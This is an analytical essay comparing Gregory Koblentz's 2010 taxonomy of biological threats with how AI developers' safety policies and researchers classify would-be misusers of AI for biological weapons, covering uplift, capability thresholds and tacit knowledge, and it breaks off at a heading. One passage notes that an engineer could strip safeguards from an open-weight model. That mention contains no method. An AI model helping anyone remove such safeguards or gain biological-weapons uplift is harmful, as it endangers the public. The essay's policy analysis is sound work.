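# Koblentz's Taxonomy of Biological Threats and Its Use in AI Misuse Threat Models

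## Why Koblentz replaced the spectrum of biological threats

In the spring of 2010, Gregory Koblentz published *Biosecurity Reconsidered*, an article on disease as a danger to states and to people, in the journal *International Security*. He was deputy director of the biodefense program at George Mason University and had published a book on biological warfare the year before. In the article, Koblentz (2010) used a table to classify biological threats by who or what can cause them and by which groups they endanger most.

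People who assess the misuse of AI face much the same question. A company that asks whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon has to decide who that person is, because help that changes nothing for a trained virologist might change a lot for a student. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected every description of threat actors in the published safety policies of twelve AI developers. A few descriptions were fairly detailed, others used labels such as "well-resourced" without explaining them, and some policies named the harm but not the person. No AI threat model seems to cite Koblentz, so the similarity isn't evidence that one field borrowed from the other.

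### How disease became a security question

On January 10, 2000, the UN Security Council debated the effect of AIDS on Africa, the first time it had treated a health problem as a threat to international security. Secretary-General Kofi Annan said that war had killed 200,000 people in Africa the previous year and AIDS more than 2.2 million. Koblentz opens with this meeting, then describes the threats that joined AIDS on the security agenda. The anthrax letters of autumn 2001 killed five people in the United States and temporarily shut the Senate. SARS, a new respiratory disease, followed in 2003, infecting more than 8,000 people in twenty-nine countries and killing 774. Within about three years, governments were dealing with a slow epidemic, a deliberate attack and a fast new outbreak, and calling all of them security problems.

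They could do so because the idea of security had widened after the Cold War to include non-military dangers, dangers from non-state groups, and the safety of people as well as states. But Koblentz thinks the risk itself had grown too, and he attributes the growth to four trends.

The first trend is the advance of science and technology. Sequencing the first human genome took thirteen years and $3 billion, but in 2007 a company sequenced one man's genome in two months for about $200,000. Much of the same skill and equipment can be used for medicine or weapons. The second trend is the emergence of new diseases. More than thirty previously unknown infectious agents, including HIV and Ebola, have been identified since 1973. Globalization spreads both knowledge and disease, and the 2009 influenza travelled as far in six weeks as earlier pandemics had in six months. Conflict had also changed,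 as wars within states, which wreck hospitals and drive people from their homes, had largely replaced wars between states. A few terrorist groups had also begun to seek mass casualties. Koblentz's example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in the mid-1990s.

Some of these trends give people new means of doing harm, some give microbes new opportunities to cause disease, and globalization does both. A scheme that covered only weapons or only epidemics would miss many of them, which seems to be largely why Koblentz wanted a single concept for the whole range.

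### Four meanings of "biosecurity"

The obvious word was biosecurity, and four professional communities were already using it for four different things.

Agricultural and environmental agencies were the first to use the term "biosecurity". They used it to mean keeping infections and pests out of crops and livestock, and later keeping out invasive species as well. Australia and New Zealand wrote this meaning into law. In the late 1990s, fear of bioterrorism gave the term a second meaning, guarding dangerous microbes in laboratories against theft, loss and misuse. Koblentz repeats a distinction between this second meaning and biosafety, which is protecting people from the microbes.

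The third meaning is the oversight of dual-use research, which is legitimate research whose results, materials or methods could also be used to do harm. The United States created an advisory board for this in 2004. The concern here is what scientists know and publish rather than the samples they store. The fourth and broadest meaning, from the US National Academies, is protection against accidental, inappropriate and malicious uses of biology and against outbreaks of new and epidemic disease, including natural ones.

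Koblentz prefers the fourth meaning. He doubts it will displace the other three, because whole professions have built on them, so he suggests telling the meanings apart with adjectives ("laboratory biosecurity", "agricultural biosecurity"). He concedes that everybody may support such a broad term while few can explain it. He quotes Andrew Price-Smith, a scholar of disease and security, who warns that calling every pathogen a national security threat muddles the analysis and damages its credibility. A broad definition can also make it harder to set priorities, and it can give so many constituencies a say in policy that they can agree only on the weakest proposal.

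Koblentz still favors the broad definition, mainly because it lets people compare threats. If different people study each threat separately, they can miss when a remedy for one makes another worse. His best example is the American response to bioterrorism. After 2001 the government funded a large expansion of biodefense research, and many more laboratories and staff began working on dangerous pathogens. This may well have improved defenses, but it also gave more people the access and skill needed for an attack and created more places where an accident could happen. Disease surveillance, by contrast, helps against several threats at once, because detecting an outbreak early is useful whatever its cause. Both effects are hard to see under any one of the narrower definitions.

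Koblentz was right about the first drawback. Walsh (2016), in *Managing Emerging Health Security Threats Since 9/11*, restated the four definitions, found none that all the disciplines could accept, and left natural disease out of his own study. A 2021 article, *Human security as biosecurity*, still called the term nebulous. *Unmet Expectations*, a 2025 survey of life scientists, uses "biosecurity" only for the intentional misuse of laboratory material and has separate names for accidents and for dual-use information. The broad definition has not become standard. The argument for comparing all the threats does not depend on that definition, but it does require some way of sorting them.

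### Taylor's spectrum and the objections to it

One common way to sort biological threats was to place them along a line. Terence Taylor directed the International Council for the Life Sciences, which promoted safety standards among scientists. In March 2006, he presented a "biological risk spectrum" to the American advisory board on dual-use research in *Enhancing Biological Security with International Cooperation* (Taylor, 2006). The spectrum had four steps: naturally occurring disease, accidents or misadventure, lack of awareness, and deliberate misuse. A published figure followed in July, which the Royal Society's *New approaches to biological risk assessment* (2009) reprints with seven labels. The two at the natural end are naturally occurring disease in general and re-emerging infections. The middle four are research with unintended consequences, laboratory accidents, scientists' lack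 of awareness, and negligence, and deliberate misuse is at the far end.

Taylor's slides suggest why he wanted a line. He was trying to bring working scientists and health ministries into a conversation that many of them distrusted, and he warned of "sensitivities" if people saw the subject only as a security matter. A line seems sensible for that purpose because it starts with ordinary disease and reaches weapons only at the far end, so a microbiologist can take part without being accused of anything.

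Koblentz also reprints the figure and grants that it is useful for listing the main areas of concern, but he rejects it as a framework for analysis. His most important objection is that the spectrum sorts events by how they come about and does not separate the parties responsible for them. A government weapons program, a terrorist cell and a man who wants to poison his wife for insurance money all occupy the same point at its far end. Yet what restrains one of them may not restrain another. Fear of retaliation helps restrain a state but has little effect on a lone scientist with laboratory access, against whom the usual measure is vetting staff. Someone choosing a policy needs to know which of these actors it is for, and the spectrum does not show this.

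Koblentz also says that the spectrum implies more continuity than exists. He gives this objection only one sentence, so readers have to work out the reasoning themselves. Neighboring points on a true spectrum, such as that of light, differ by a small amount of the same property. It is hard to name a property that increases from malaria to a laboratory leak to an attack. Human involvement is a plausible candidate, since Koblentz acknowledges in a footnote that "nature" is a misnomer because human behavior heavily influences even natural outbreaks. But deliberate misuse involves an intention to do harm and negligence doesn't, which looks like a break in the spectrum.

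Uncertainty about an outbreak's origin is a gap in the evidence, though a defender of the spectrum might argue that real outbreaks often do fall between categories. *The vital importance of a web of prevention for effective biosafety*, which sorts outbreaks into the same natural, accidental and deliberate classes, points out that an outbreak's origin can be difficult or even impossible to establish, and cites the dispute over the virus that causes COVID-19. But even if nobody can tell whether a virus came from an animal or a laboratory, it still came from one or the other.

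The remaining two objections concern lumping. Putting all natural disease in one category hides whether a disease affects security directly or indirectly, and how much. The influenza of 1918–19 killed more than 50 million people, and Koblentz thinks a similarly severe pandemic could destabilize governments. Malaria and tuberculosis steadily kill many people, but they mainly harm individuals and communities. Taylor's figure does have two labels at the natural end, but they separate diseases by whether they are re-emerging, which is a poor guide to how a disease affects a state.

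Koblentz also objects to grouping all deliberate misuse together, partly in response to Barry Kellman's term "bioviolence", which covers any hostile use of microbes or their products. In 2010, Koblentz judged that states had the most ability to cause mass casualties with biological weapons and the least interest in doing so, that criminals had almost none of either, and that some terrorist groups had the interest but had not shown the ability. Whether or not those judgments still hold, an actor can have the ability without the intention, or the intention without the ability, and a single category for deliberate misuse gives no way to record this.

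Despite these objections, the spectrum has some use in planning. The *Web of prevention* article shows that its three-part division can support a kind of strategy, because each class has its traditional remedy: public health for natural disease, biosafety for accidents, and biosecurity and disarmament for attacks. The Royal Society also used the spectrum. It concluded that natural disease poses the greatest international risk, and that measures which help across the whole range are the safer choice, given how little anyone knows about the likelihood of an attack. Koblentz recommends something very similar. But the Royal Society's report divides deliberate risks into those from states and those from non-state groups, and it records that participants disagreed over which were worse. The spectrum doesn't include that division, so the Royal Society had to add it, which is more or less what Koblentz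 said anyone who wanted a strategy from the spectrum would have to do. His replacement includes the division because it sorts threats by their source and by the group most at risk.

### What "calibrating" can mean

The article's subtitle, *Calibrating Biological Threats and Responses*, could mislead. Calibrating an instrument means checking it against a known standard, and a forecaster is calibrated if events given a 10 percent chance happen about a tenth of the time. Koblentz does not calibrate threats in either sense. He does not define the word, and his table contains no probabilities. He says he wants to provide a framework for debates over biosecurity without settling them, and he describes the table as showing the dominant views on how to categorize these threats, without claiming that experts agree.

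Koblentz is cautious because, apart from natural diseases such as AIDS, the events in question are rare. Experts have only a handful of attacks, mass-casualty laboratory accidents and influenza pandemics to learn from, and they do not fully understand why most of those happened. Analysts often respond by calling a feared event "low probability, high consequence". Koblentz calls this label a crutch, adequate for flagging a new issue but not for guiding long-term policy. He would also distrust any risk assessment that lacks empirical data, has a hidden method and is presented with great confidence. Fear also distorts judgment. Before 2009, health agencies were watching for H5N1 influenza from birds in Asia, but the pandemic that year came from an H1N1 strain in pigs in North America.

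So calibrating can only mean matching the response to the kind of threat, once it is clear who poses it and who would suffer. The table can show that two people arguing about "bioterrorism" have different actors in mind, but not which of those threats should get the funding.

### The vocabulary of AI threat assessment

AI developers have had to make decisions under a similar shortage of evidence, and four terms describe how they go about it.

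A frontier safety policy is a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when they appear. Companies began publishing such policies in September 2023, and twelve had done so by the end of 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by METR, a research nonprofit that helped originate the idea. Zhang describes the policies as nested if-then commitments, which require a company to take specific actions if a model has specific capabilities.

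Each rule is based on a threat model, an explicit account of who might cause a harm, by what route and with what resources. In practice the route often gets more attention than the actor. The technical report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers both, examining what a model can do, who might misuse it and under what conditions.

The capability threshold is the "if" in the commitment, the level of dangerous ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) quotes two from the developer Anthropic for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, and the upper one covers help to stronger groups in causing far worse harm. As a precaution, Anthropic provisionally declared in May 2025 that its model Claude Opus 4 had crossed the lower one. *International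 AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Unlike Koblentz's table, a threshold fixes a point at which somebody has to act, but it doesn't require an estimate of how likely an attack is.

The thresholds are mostly meant to capture uplift, or how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other tools available. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found that most published policies share one core test, which is whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise toward a biological threat, compared with other available resources. The measured uplift depends on which resources a developer chooses for the comparison. OpenAI's policy, as METR quotes it, compares the company's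 models with the tools of 2021. Against that baseline, all the help AI has come to offer since then counts as uplift, whereas a comparison with last year's model might show almost none.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label, partly because the word presumes that AI access improves performance, which the evidence does not always support. Uplift is also difficult to measure directly. In the pilot study *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), researchers gave some participants an AI system plus the internet and others the internet alone, and asked them to carry out a common but complex laboratory procedure. The study was too small to yield a statistically significant result. The researchers also said that the field has no agreed ontology of AI risk in biology, meaning a shared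 scheme of what the risks are and how they relate. Koblentz had made a similar complaint about biosecurity fifteen years earlier.

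## The taxonomy's sources, groups at risk and treatment of capability

Koblentz's remedy was a table that classifies biological threats by their source and by the group most at risk. The source can be states, nonstate actors (terrorists, criminals and scientists) or nature. The group most at risk can be states themselves or the individuals, communities and societies within them. Koblentz thinks that how people see and respond to a threat depends largely on the combination of source and group at risk.

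| Source of the threat | States most at risk | Individuals, communities and societies most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| States | 1: biological warfare against other states | 2: biological warfare against individuals and opposition groups |
| Nonstate actors | 3a: biological terrorism; 3b: dual-use research | 4a: biocrimes; 4b: laboratory accidents |
| Nature | 5: pandemic diseases | 6: endemic and epidemic diseases |

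Koblentz admits that deciding when a disease endangers a state is "an inexact science", and he doesn't choose between two tests for it. Barry Buzan, a theorist of international security, counts a problem as a security threat once someone has successfully presented it as a danger to survival that justifies emergency measures. Under Price-Smith's test, a disease qualifies if, in a year, it costs a country at least 1 percent of its economic output, kills at least 1 percent of adults or severely debilitates 10 percent of them. Because Buzan's test depends on persuasion rather than damage, a frightening disease that kills few people could pass it and fail Price-Smith's.

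### The eight cells

Cell 1 is biological warfare between states. Iraq, for example, deployed missile warheads and aerial bombs filled with biological agents during the 1991 Gulf War but did not use them. Koblentz lists only two confirmed cases of modern states using such weapons on each other: German sabotage of animals bound for the Allies in the First World War, and Japan's attacks on China between 1939 and 1942. Governments have more often used these weapons on people who could not retaliate in kind, and those attacks belong in cell 2. In 1978 Bulgaria, with Soviet help, used the poison ricin against two dissidents living in the West. Koblentz calls the use of biological weapons against internal opponents the most common and least studied kind of biological warfare.

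Terrorism is in cell 3a because terrorists want political change, so even a small attack threatens a state's institutions and legitimacy. Before the anthrax letters, the only terrorist group to have caused casualties with a biological agent was the followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, who made 750 people ill in a small Oregon town. Crime is in cell 4a because criminals want personal gain and choose a few specific victims. In 2009 prosecutors indicted a Chicago-area man for illegally obtaining a toxin, allegedly to kill his wife and collect $20 million in life insurance.

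The other two nonstate cells cover dual-use research and accidents. Koblentz's examples of dual-use research (cell 3b) include the re-creation of the 1918–19 influenza virus, which some scientists criticized as unsafe and others thought nobody should have attempted. He gives no separate reason for putting this research in the state column, but presumably it belongs there because its results could make biological warfare or terrorism easier. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Preventing Catastrophic Bioterrorism* cites a 2021 index in which 94 percent of countries had no national oversight measures for such research.

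Laboratory accidents (cell 4b) mostly endanger researchers and nearby communities. In April 1979 an accident at a military facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, released anthrax spores that killed at least sixty-six people.

In the bottom row, pandemics are in cell 5 and other infectious diseases in cell 6. By the estimates Koblentz had in 2010, a pandemic like that of 1918–19 could kill 180 to 360 million people, enough to threaten governments too. Malaria and tuberculosis are in cell 6 because nobody has shown that such diseases cause conflict. The columns don't measure how much harm a threat does, since infectious diseases accounted for about a quarter of the world's 58.7 million deaths in 2004 and war for 0.3 percent.

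### Where capability comes in

The table does not record how capable an attacker is. A group of three amateurs and a rich organization that employs microbiologists both go in cell 3a if both want political change. Koblentz discusses capability in the text, where he judges it for each kind of actor together with intention.

Koblentz objected to the term "bioviolence" because he judged that states were able but unwilling to cause mass casualties, that criminals were neither able nor willing, and that some terrorist groups were willing but had not demonstrated the ability. He attributes states' restraint to fear of retaliation, norms against biological weapons and doubts about how well the weapons would work. A senior intelligence official told him in 2008 that fifteen terrorist groups had expressed interest in biological weapons and that three had shown a commitment to acquiring the means to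 cause mass casualties. These numbers are now old, and outsiders could not check them even then because they came from an interview with an unnamed official.

This comparison suggests where a policy might work. If a state already has the scientists and factories, removing its capability is hard, and changing what its leaders want may be easier. *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Yassif, Korol and Kane, 2023) looks for ways to prevent state weapons programs by shaping intentions. That approach would make less sense for a group that already wants mass casualties and lacks only the means.

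However, a group that has not demonstrated a capability may still have it. Koblentz points out that there have been few bioterrorist attacks, considering how easy people say they are. Perhaps few groups want to carry one out, or perhaps it is harder than people assume, or both. There have been too few serious attempts to be sure which explanation matters more.

### Aum Shinrikyo and Bruce Ivins

The best evidence that it is hard to cause mass casualties with biological weapons comes from Aum Shinrikyo. The cult was large, wanted mass casualties, and made a concerted effort to produce deadly pathogens and toxins, but it failed to injure anyone with them. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed twelve people and injured about 5,000, used a chemical weapon. Walsh attributes the biological failure partly to a lack of scientific and technological skills. Koblentz describes reports that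 the cult used genetic engineering as apocryphal, and cites the arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg, who traced how misinformation about the cult's program spread from one publication to another.

Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's main biodefense laboratory, was skilled in working with anthrax, having done so for more than twenty years. In August 2008 the FBI named him as the sole perpetrator of the 2001 anthrax letters. He had killed himself before prosecutors could indict him, so no court tested the case.

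If the FBI was right, Ivins alone did what Aum, a large cult, could not. Koblentz attributes this to experience, skills and access to resources that only someone affiliated with a state-run program could have had. Those resources included a dangerous strain, a well-equipped laboratory and vaccination against the disease. Walsh notes that, in the FBI's account, Ivins still had difficulty producing the material. Aum's failure is less surprising given that an expert struggled under nearly ideal conditions.

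Koblentz discusses this case under terrorism because the taxonomy has no category for lone actors, but the fit is awkward. The label "nonstate actor" reflects that the alleged attacker acted alone, but not that he relied on what a government had built. The motive is also uncertain. The FBI suggested frustration at the slow progress of the vaccine programs on which Ivins worked, while Koblentz thinks the letters may have been a warning that the country needed better defenses. Such a warning would be a political aim, making the sender a terrorist by Koblentz's definition. Frustration at work seems closer to the personal gain, sometimes psychological, by which he defines a criminal.

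Access matters more for prevention than the classification does. By 2009, more than 14,000 people worked in over 1,300 high-containment laboratories in the United States, and Koblentz thought many of them had much of what Ivins had. This does not mean that many of them were dangerous. Walsh describes insider theft as apparently rare but very hard to detect. Background checks can flag risky applicants, but they can't screen out people whose intentions change after they are hired.

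### Three flaws in dual-use threat assessments

Capability matters most in Koblentz's discussion of dual-use research, where he thinks analysts often exaggerate the threat. He finds three flaws in their assessments.

A government's ability to engineer a pathogen is weak evidence that a terrorist group that has struggled with much cruder attacks could do the same, because a government can pay for teams and laboratories for years. Some analysts still credit terrorists with the capabilities of states. Charles Allen, then the intelligence chief at the Department of Homeland Security, was more cautious, telling Congress in the mid-2000s that terrorists were at an early stage and that he did not expect them to progress rapidly to such sophisticated methods.

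Analysts also tend to ask what is technically possible and ignore whether anyone wants to do it. As of 2010, Koblentz knew of no terrorist group that had tried to engineer a pathogen. The anthrax letters had caused enormous disruption with an unmodified agent, so he thought terrorists had little reason to attempt something harder. This seems right for groups that want attention or want to spread fear. It is less reassuring about the few that want to kill as many people as possible, because a small attack would not achieve their goal.

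The last flaw is what Koblentz calls "technological determinism", roughly the assumption that people will be able to use a technology once it is available. He relies here on Kathleen Vogel, who studies the social side of biological weapons. Vogel argues that besides equipment and scientific papers, people need laboratory skills, colleagues from several disciplines, and tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by working alongside others and that written instructions do not fully convey. She thinks these are hard to acquire over the internet or outside a long-standing scientific community.

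The Aum and Ivins cases both fit Vogel's argument, although two cases can't establish how large the barrier is. The argument also depends on how people learn laboratory work. If someone could get the same help without joining a scientific community, the barrier would be lower, even with the same equipment and papers.

### Testing the table

Few later scholars seem to have criticized the table directly, but its own examples raise some problems.

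The Sverdlovsk accident is the clearest example of an event that fits the taxonomy poorly. A state ran the facility and was making weapons there, but Koblentz discusses the accident in cell 4b, in the nonstate row, even though he says that state weapons programs have historically posed the greatest risk of laboratory accidents. Cell 2 would match the source and the victims, but it is for deliberate attacks.

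The table has no axis for intention. In the nonstate row, letters mark it instead, with 3a and 4a for deliberate attacks and 3b and 4b for risks from research and accidents. The state row has no such division, so it has no place for a state's accidents. Taylor's spectrum did separate accidents from deliberate misuse. The missing axis matters because someone who treats Sverdlovsk purely as a laboratory accident will recommend better biosafety, although much of the danger came from a government producing anthrax for war.

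The "scientist" category raises a related difficulty because it describes a job, while "terrorist" and "criminal" describe what somebody wants. One microbiologist could publish a result that helps an attacker (3b), cause an accident (4b) or, as the FBI alleged of Ivins, carry out an attack (3a). The usual measures against these are research oversight, biosafety and staff vetting, respectively. Knowing that the source of a threat is a scientist therefore gives little indication of which measure is needed.

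The columns also follow inconsistent criteria. Koblentz assigns terrorism by the attacker's purpose, crime by the choice of victims, and disease mainly by its effect on states. So an attack that kills five people can count as a threat to a state while a disease that kills a million does not. He also discusses SARS under cell 6, although he cites the political scientist Yanzhong Huang's judgment that the botched response to it gave China's leaders their worst social and political crisis since 1989.

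AIDS is in the state column, although Koblentz reviews the evidence against putting it there. Scholars had predicted that AIDS would cripple peacekeeping, but UN peacekeeping forces grew from 18,000 people in January 2000 to more than 90,000 in January 2009. Stefan Elbe, an early proponent of treating AIDS as a threat to international security, had changed his mind. Koblentz can keep AIDS in cell 5 because he intends the table to show the dominant views. A threat's position is therefore evidence of what people believed about it in 2010, and only indirectly of who was in danger.

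Placing a threat in a single column can leave out other groups it endangers, as COVID-19 shows. *Human security as biosecurity* treats the pandemic as a threat to both individuals and states. The pandemic had killed 1.82 million people by the end of 2020, and the Chinese government reported that its economy had shrunk by 6.8 percent in the first quarter of that year. Koblentz could fairly reply that the table shows only who is most at risk, and that cell 5 never implied individuals were safe. But a planner who has to protect both groups would still want to know how much each stands to lose.

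Crime also no longer fits within its column of the taxonomy. Walsh reports that professionals disagree about where bioterrorism ends and biocrime begins. He adds that companies that skimp on food quality, or smugglers who bring in controlled plants and animals, can harm whole economies, so some criminals now threaten states without any political aim.

The dominant views also differ between countries. *Biosecurity as a boundary object* (2016) compares disputes over research on dangerous pathogens in the United States and Israel. Americans mostly argued about the social risks and benefits of the research, and Israelis about how far the state should restrict scientific freedom. Koblentz relies heavily on American reports, and his table might look different if an Israeli had made it.

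### Implications for risk assessment

Koblentz's advice on risk assessment remains sound despite most of these problems, because it depends less on exactly how each threat is classified. He starts by noting that there is little evidence about such rare events, and quotes the researcher Sanford Weiner's warning that uncertainty makes room for spurious expertise and organizations' own agendas.

With better numbers, dread would still distort how people judge the threat. Psychologists have found that people especially fear harms that are involuntary, indiscriminate and invisible, and infectious disease is all three. This fear leads people to overestimate how common and severe such harms are, and governments plan for the worst case.

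Public warnings can reduce or increase the threats they describe. Koblentz thinks that calling AIDS a security threat probably helped prevent the predicted outcome. International spending on AIDS in developing countries rose from $1.5 billion in 2000 to $10 billion in 2007, although some of that money might have come anyway. Warnings about bioterrorism may have increased the threat. In a memo that American forces found in Afghanistan, al-Qaida's second-in-command, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote that the group noticed biological weapons only after its enemies kept saying how simple they were to make. This is only one memo, but it is direct evidence that warnings can draw attackers' attention to a weapon.

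Anna Zmorzynska and Iris Hunger argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2008 that the security label also makes an activity less transparent and less accountable to the public. The label can distort medical decisions too. In 2003, as the United States prepared to invade Iraq, it planned to vaccinate 500,000 health workers against smallpox for security reasons. Fewer than 40,000 received the vaccine before the government suspended the program.

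Given this uncertainty, Koblentz favors policies that work against many threats or against the most likely ones. His main example is disease surveillance, which is also useful in years with no attack, unlike a sensor for smuggled nuclear material. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, similarly recommends identifying the steps by which a pathogen or toxin comes to cause harm and choosing policies that intervene at different steps, whatever the source. Which cell of the taxonomy a threat is in matters less for measures like these.

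But Koblentz agrees with the legal scholars David Fidler and Lawrence Gostin that people usually overstate such synergies. In 2001 the US military applied a program designed for nuclear weapons to its biological research. Microbes multiply, so keeping an exact inventory of them is much harder than for nuclear material, which is stable and measurable. The program's name, "biosurety", also drew objections, because foreigners might take it as a sign that the United States had a biological weapons program.

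Other policies reduce one risk and increase another. The growth of American biodefense research after 2001 gave more people access to pathogens, and it may also have alarmed other governments and given them an excuse for their own weapons programs. Enemark's *Biosecurity Dilemmas* was later organized around such trade-offs, including the choice between protecting against a disease and proliferating the means to spread it. COVID-19 added a trade-off between controlling an outbreak and limiting the harm done by the controls. Enemark told the UK Parliament that the government's biosecurity strategy had not adequately anticipated how hard it would be to control a major outbreak by nonmedical means without excessive harm to society.

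## How AI threat models classify possible misusers

AI researchers classify possible misusers mainly by capability, which Koblentz left out of his table. There is no sign that they read his article and set out to fill that gap.

### Whether the AI schemes descend from Koblentz

No AI paper or safety policy seems to cite Koblentz's 2010 article, and he does not seem to have applied his table to AI himself. The lack of citations is weak evidence that his work had no influence, since people can use an idea without citing it. Zhang's thesis is probably the strongest example, because it does not cite Koblentz even though Zhang searched research on terrorism and biosecurity for earlier ways of profiling attackers.

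Some of the people who shaped AI threat models have worked with Koblentz and may well know his taxonomy. His CV lists three papers with Jonas Sandbrink, who wrote an early and influential article on AI and biological weapons, and one with Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that has published its own scheme for grading misusers. Bengio and colleagues cite one of the papers with Sandbrink. But the papers with Sandbrink concern dual-use risks in vaccine and virus research, and the one with Nelson is about tracing engineered organisms to their makers, so none of this shows that anyone borrowed his taxonomy.

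Both groups also draw on the same line of scholarship. Koblentz relied on Vogel for the argument that weapons work needs tacit knowledge. Sandbrink, Zhang, and Bengio and colleagues all cite a later book in that tradition, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), on how problems of expertise and organization hinder weapons programs. This shared scholarship probably explains more of the similarity than the personal connections do.

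Other similarities are looser. CSET's *Anticipating Biological Risk* opens with natural diseases, laboratory accidents and deliberate threats, which is closer to Taylor's spectrum than to the table Koblentz replaced it with. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, argue that the risk from an AI tool depends partly on its users' expertise, intent and access to laboratories, much as Koblentz judged capability and intention together. Nelson and Rose, in *Report launch*, ask for "a calibrated understanding" of the threat, which resembles Koblentz's subtitle. Anyone thinking about attackers could arrive at these ideas independently.

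### Lowering barriers and raising the ceiling

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) separates two kinds of AI tool by whom they would help. Large language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can explain a subject to a beginner and help when an experiment goes wrong. They would mainly lower barriers, letting more people do what only a few can do now. Biological design tools learn from biological data and help scientists design proteins and other biological agents. They would mainly raise the ceiling, meaning the worst harm the most capable people could cause.

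Sandbrink distinguished four situations. With neither language models nor biological design tools, most people cannot obtain a dangerous agent, and only a few actors could cause large-scale harm. Language models alone increase the number of people who could cause harm on that scale. Design tools alone increase the harm those few actors could cause. With both, many people could cause this greater harm, which is the worst of the four situations.

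The argument about barriers depends on what sort of tacit knowledge an attacker lacks. Sandbrink divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. "Somatic" knowledge is physical skill, such as the feel of using a pipette. "Weak" tacit knowledge could be put into words, but nobody has documented it well. "Communal" knowledge is spread across specialists in different fields. Sandbrink expected AI assistants to help with the weak and communal kinds but not much with the somatic kind, at least until laboratory robots improved. If that is right, it matters for Koblentz's argument, because Vogel's point was partly that a would-be attacker needs colleagues from several disciplines. A model that can replace some of those colleagues lowers that barrier, even if the attacker still lacks hands-on laboratory skill.

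An AI model could also raise the risk even if its help is poor. If AI makes laboratory work seem more achievable, more people may attempt it, and Sandbrink points out that more attempts mean more chances for one to succeed. Koblentz was unsure whether bioterrorism is rare because few groups want to try it or because it is hard. Beliefs about how hard it is could change how many groups want to try.

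Raising the ceiling of harm could also affect whether states want biological weapons. Koblentz attributed states' restraint partly to doubts about how well the weapons would work. Sandbrink notes that the United States developed biological weapons in the 1960s but never included them in its war plans, because they had a short shelf life and might harm friendly troops. Design tools that made such weapons more predictable could make them more attractive. Assessing capability and intention separately is useful, but a large enough change in one can alter the other.

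Sandbrink called these risks largely speculative in 2023 and expected the two kinds of tool to converge. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Richard Moulange, a researcher at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, who expects people to ask their biology questions to AI agents that will run the specialized tools and explain the results. A single product could then increase both the number of people able to do harm and the amount of harm they could do, though the two effects are still worth separating.

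### Grading individuals and groups

Analysts need a way to grade people before they can say whom a tool helps. In 2024 Sophie Rose and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience proposed one in *The Near-Term Impact of AI on Biological Misuse*. According to Zhang, they separated individuals from groups and graded each on four abilities: AI research, training large models from scratch, customizing existing models, and biological research. Zhang considers efforts like this valuable but limited to their own domains.

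It is useful to grade skill with AI separately from skill in biology, which Koblentz had no reason to do in 2010, because an expert in one may have little skill in the other. An engineer who can retrain a model but has never worked in a laboratory may be able to remove the safeguards from a model that anyone can download. A virologist who has only ever typed questions into a chatbot has to get past whatever safeguards the company that runs the chatbot has put in place.

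### How developers describe the people they worry about

Zhang's survey of twelve developers records the wording of their frontier safety policies as of April 21, 2026. Four (Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia and xAI) did not describe who might misuse AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which developers usually treat as one category. Five of the others gave differing descriptions.

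| Developer | Less capable actors | More capable actors |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree | "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" |
| OpenAI | "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | "an expert" |
| Meta | "Small cells of low or moderate skill actors" | "A well-resourced group of high-skilled actors" |
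| Microsoft | a "medium-skilled actor", for example someone with a science or engineering education | "an existing expert", with PhD-level education in a related field |
| Google DeepMind | "low to medium resourced actors" | no separate description |

Developers revise these policies often. Anthropic's and Meta's versions were less than three weeks old when Zhang recorded them, and any of the wording may have changed since.

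The companies use different criteria to classify possible misusers, as well as different cutoffs. Microsoft grades people by education and Google DeepMind by resources, while Meta refers to both skill and resources. A retired professor of microbiology with a few hundred dollars to spend would be an expert under Microsoft's criteria and a low-resourced actor under Google DeepMind's. If both companies reported that their models gave "low-level" actors no significant help, their claims would be about different people.

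Developers also differ on how much training a "novice" has. OpenAI's novice has some relevant training, and Anthropic gives a university degree as an example of a basic background. G42, a developer in Abu Dhabi, refers to someone with "only introductory biology experience". Many more people fit G42's description than have a science degree, and they presumably need more help.

Very few of the descriptions specify the type of actor. OpenAI mentions "terrorists" and "non-state actors", but most of the rest give only levels of skill and resources. None of the phrases that Zhang collected for these weapons names a state, although some of Anthropic's are broad enough to include one. Google DeepMind names "well-resourced state actors", but for cyberattacks. Anthropic has considered states elsewhere, saying in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could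 help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

Zhang's main complaint is that vague descriptions make it impossible to check whether a test is realistic. Meta, for example, says it wants to model "competent, incentivized adversaries". A tester who doesn't know which adversaries the company fears has to guess how many attempts to give the model at a task. Five might be right for someone in a hurry and a hundred for a patient group with money. The fullest description in the survey concerns hacking and is specific enough to design a test around. Magic, a small developer, specifies a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing.

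A company that releases a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can't recall them or see what people do with them, so it has to consider misuse before release. Developers of these open-weight models therefore have some of the strongest reasons to describe possible attackers, but Zhang found that major ones, including DeepSeek and MiniMax, have largely not disclosed which attackers they consider.

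### Zhang's six attributes

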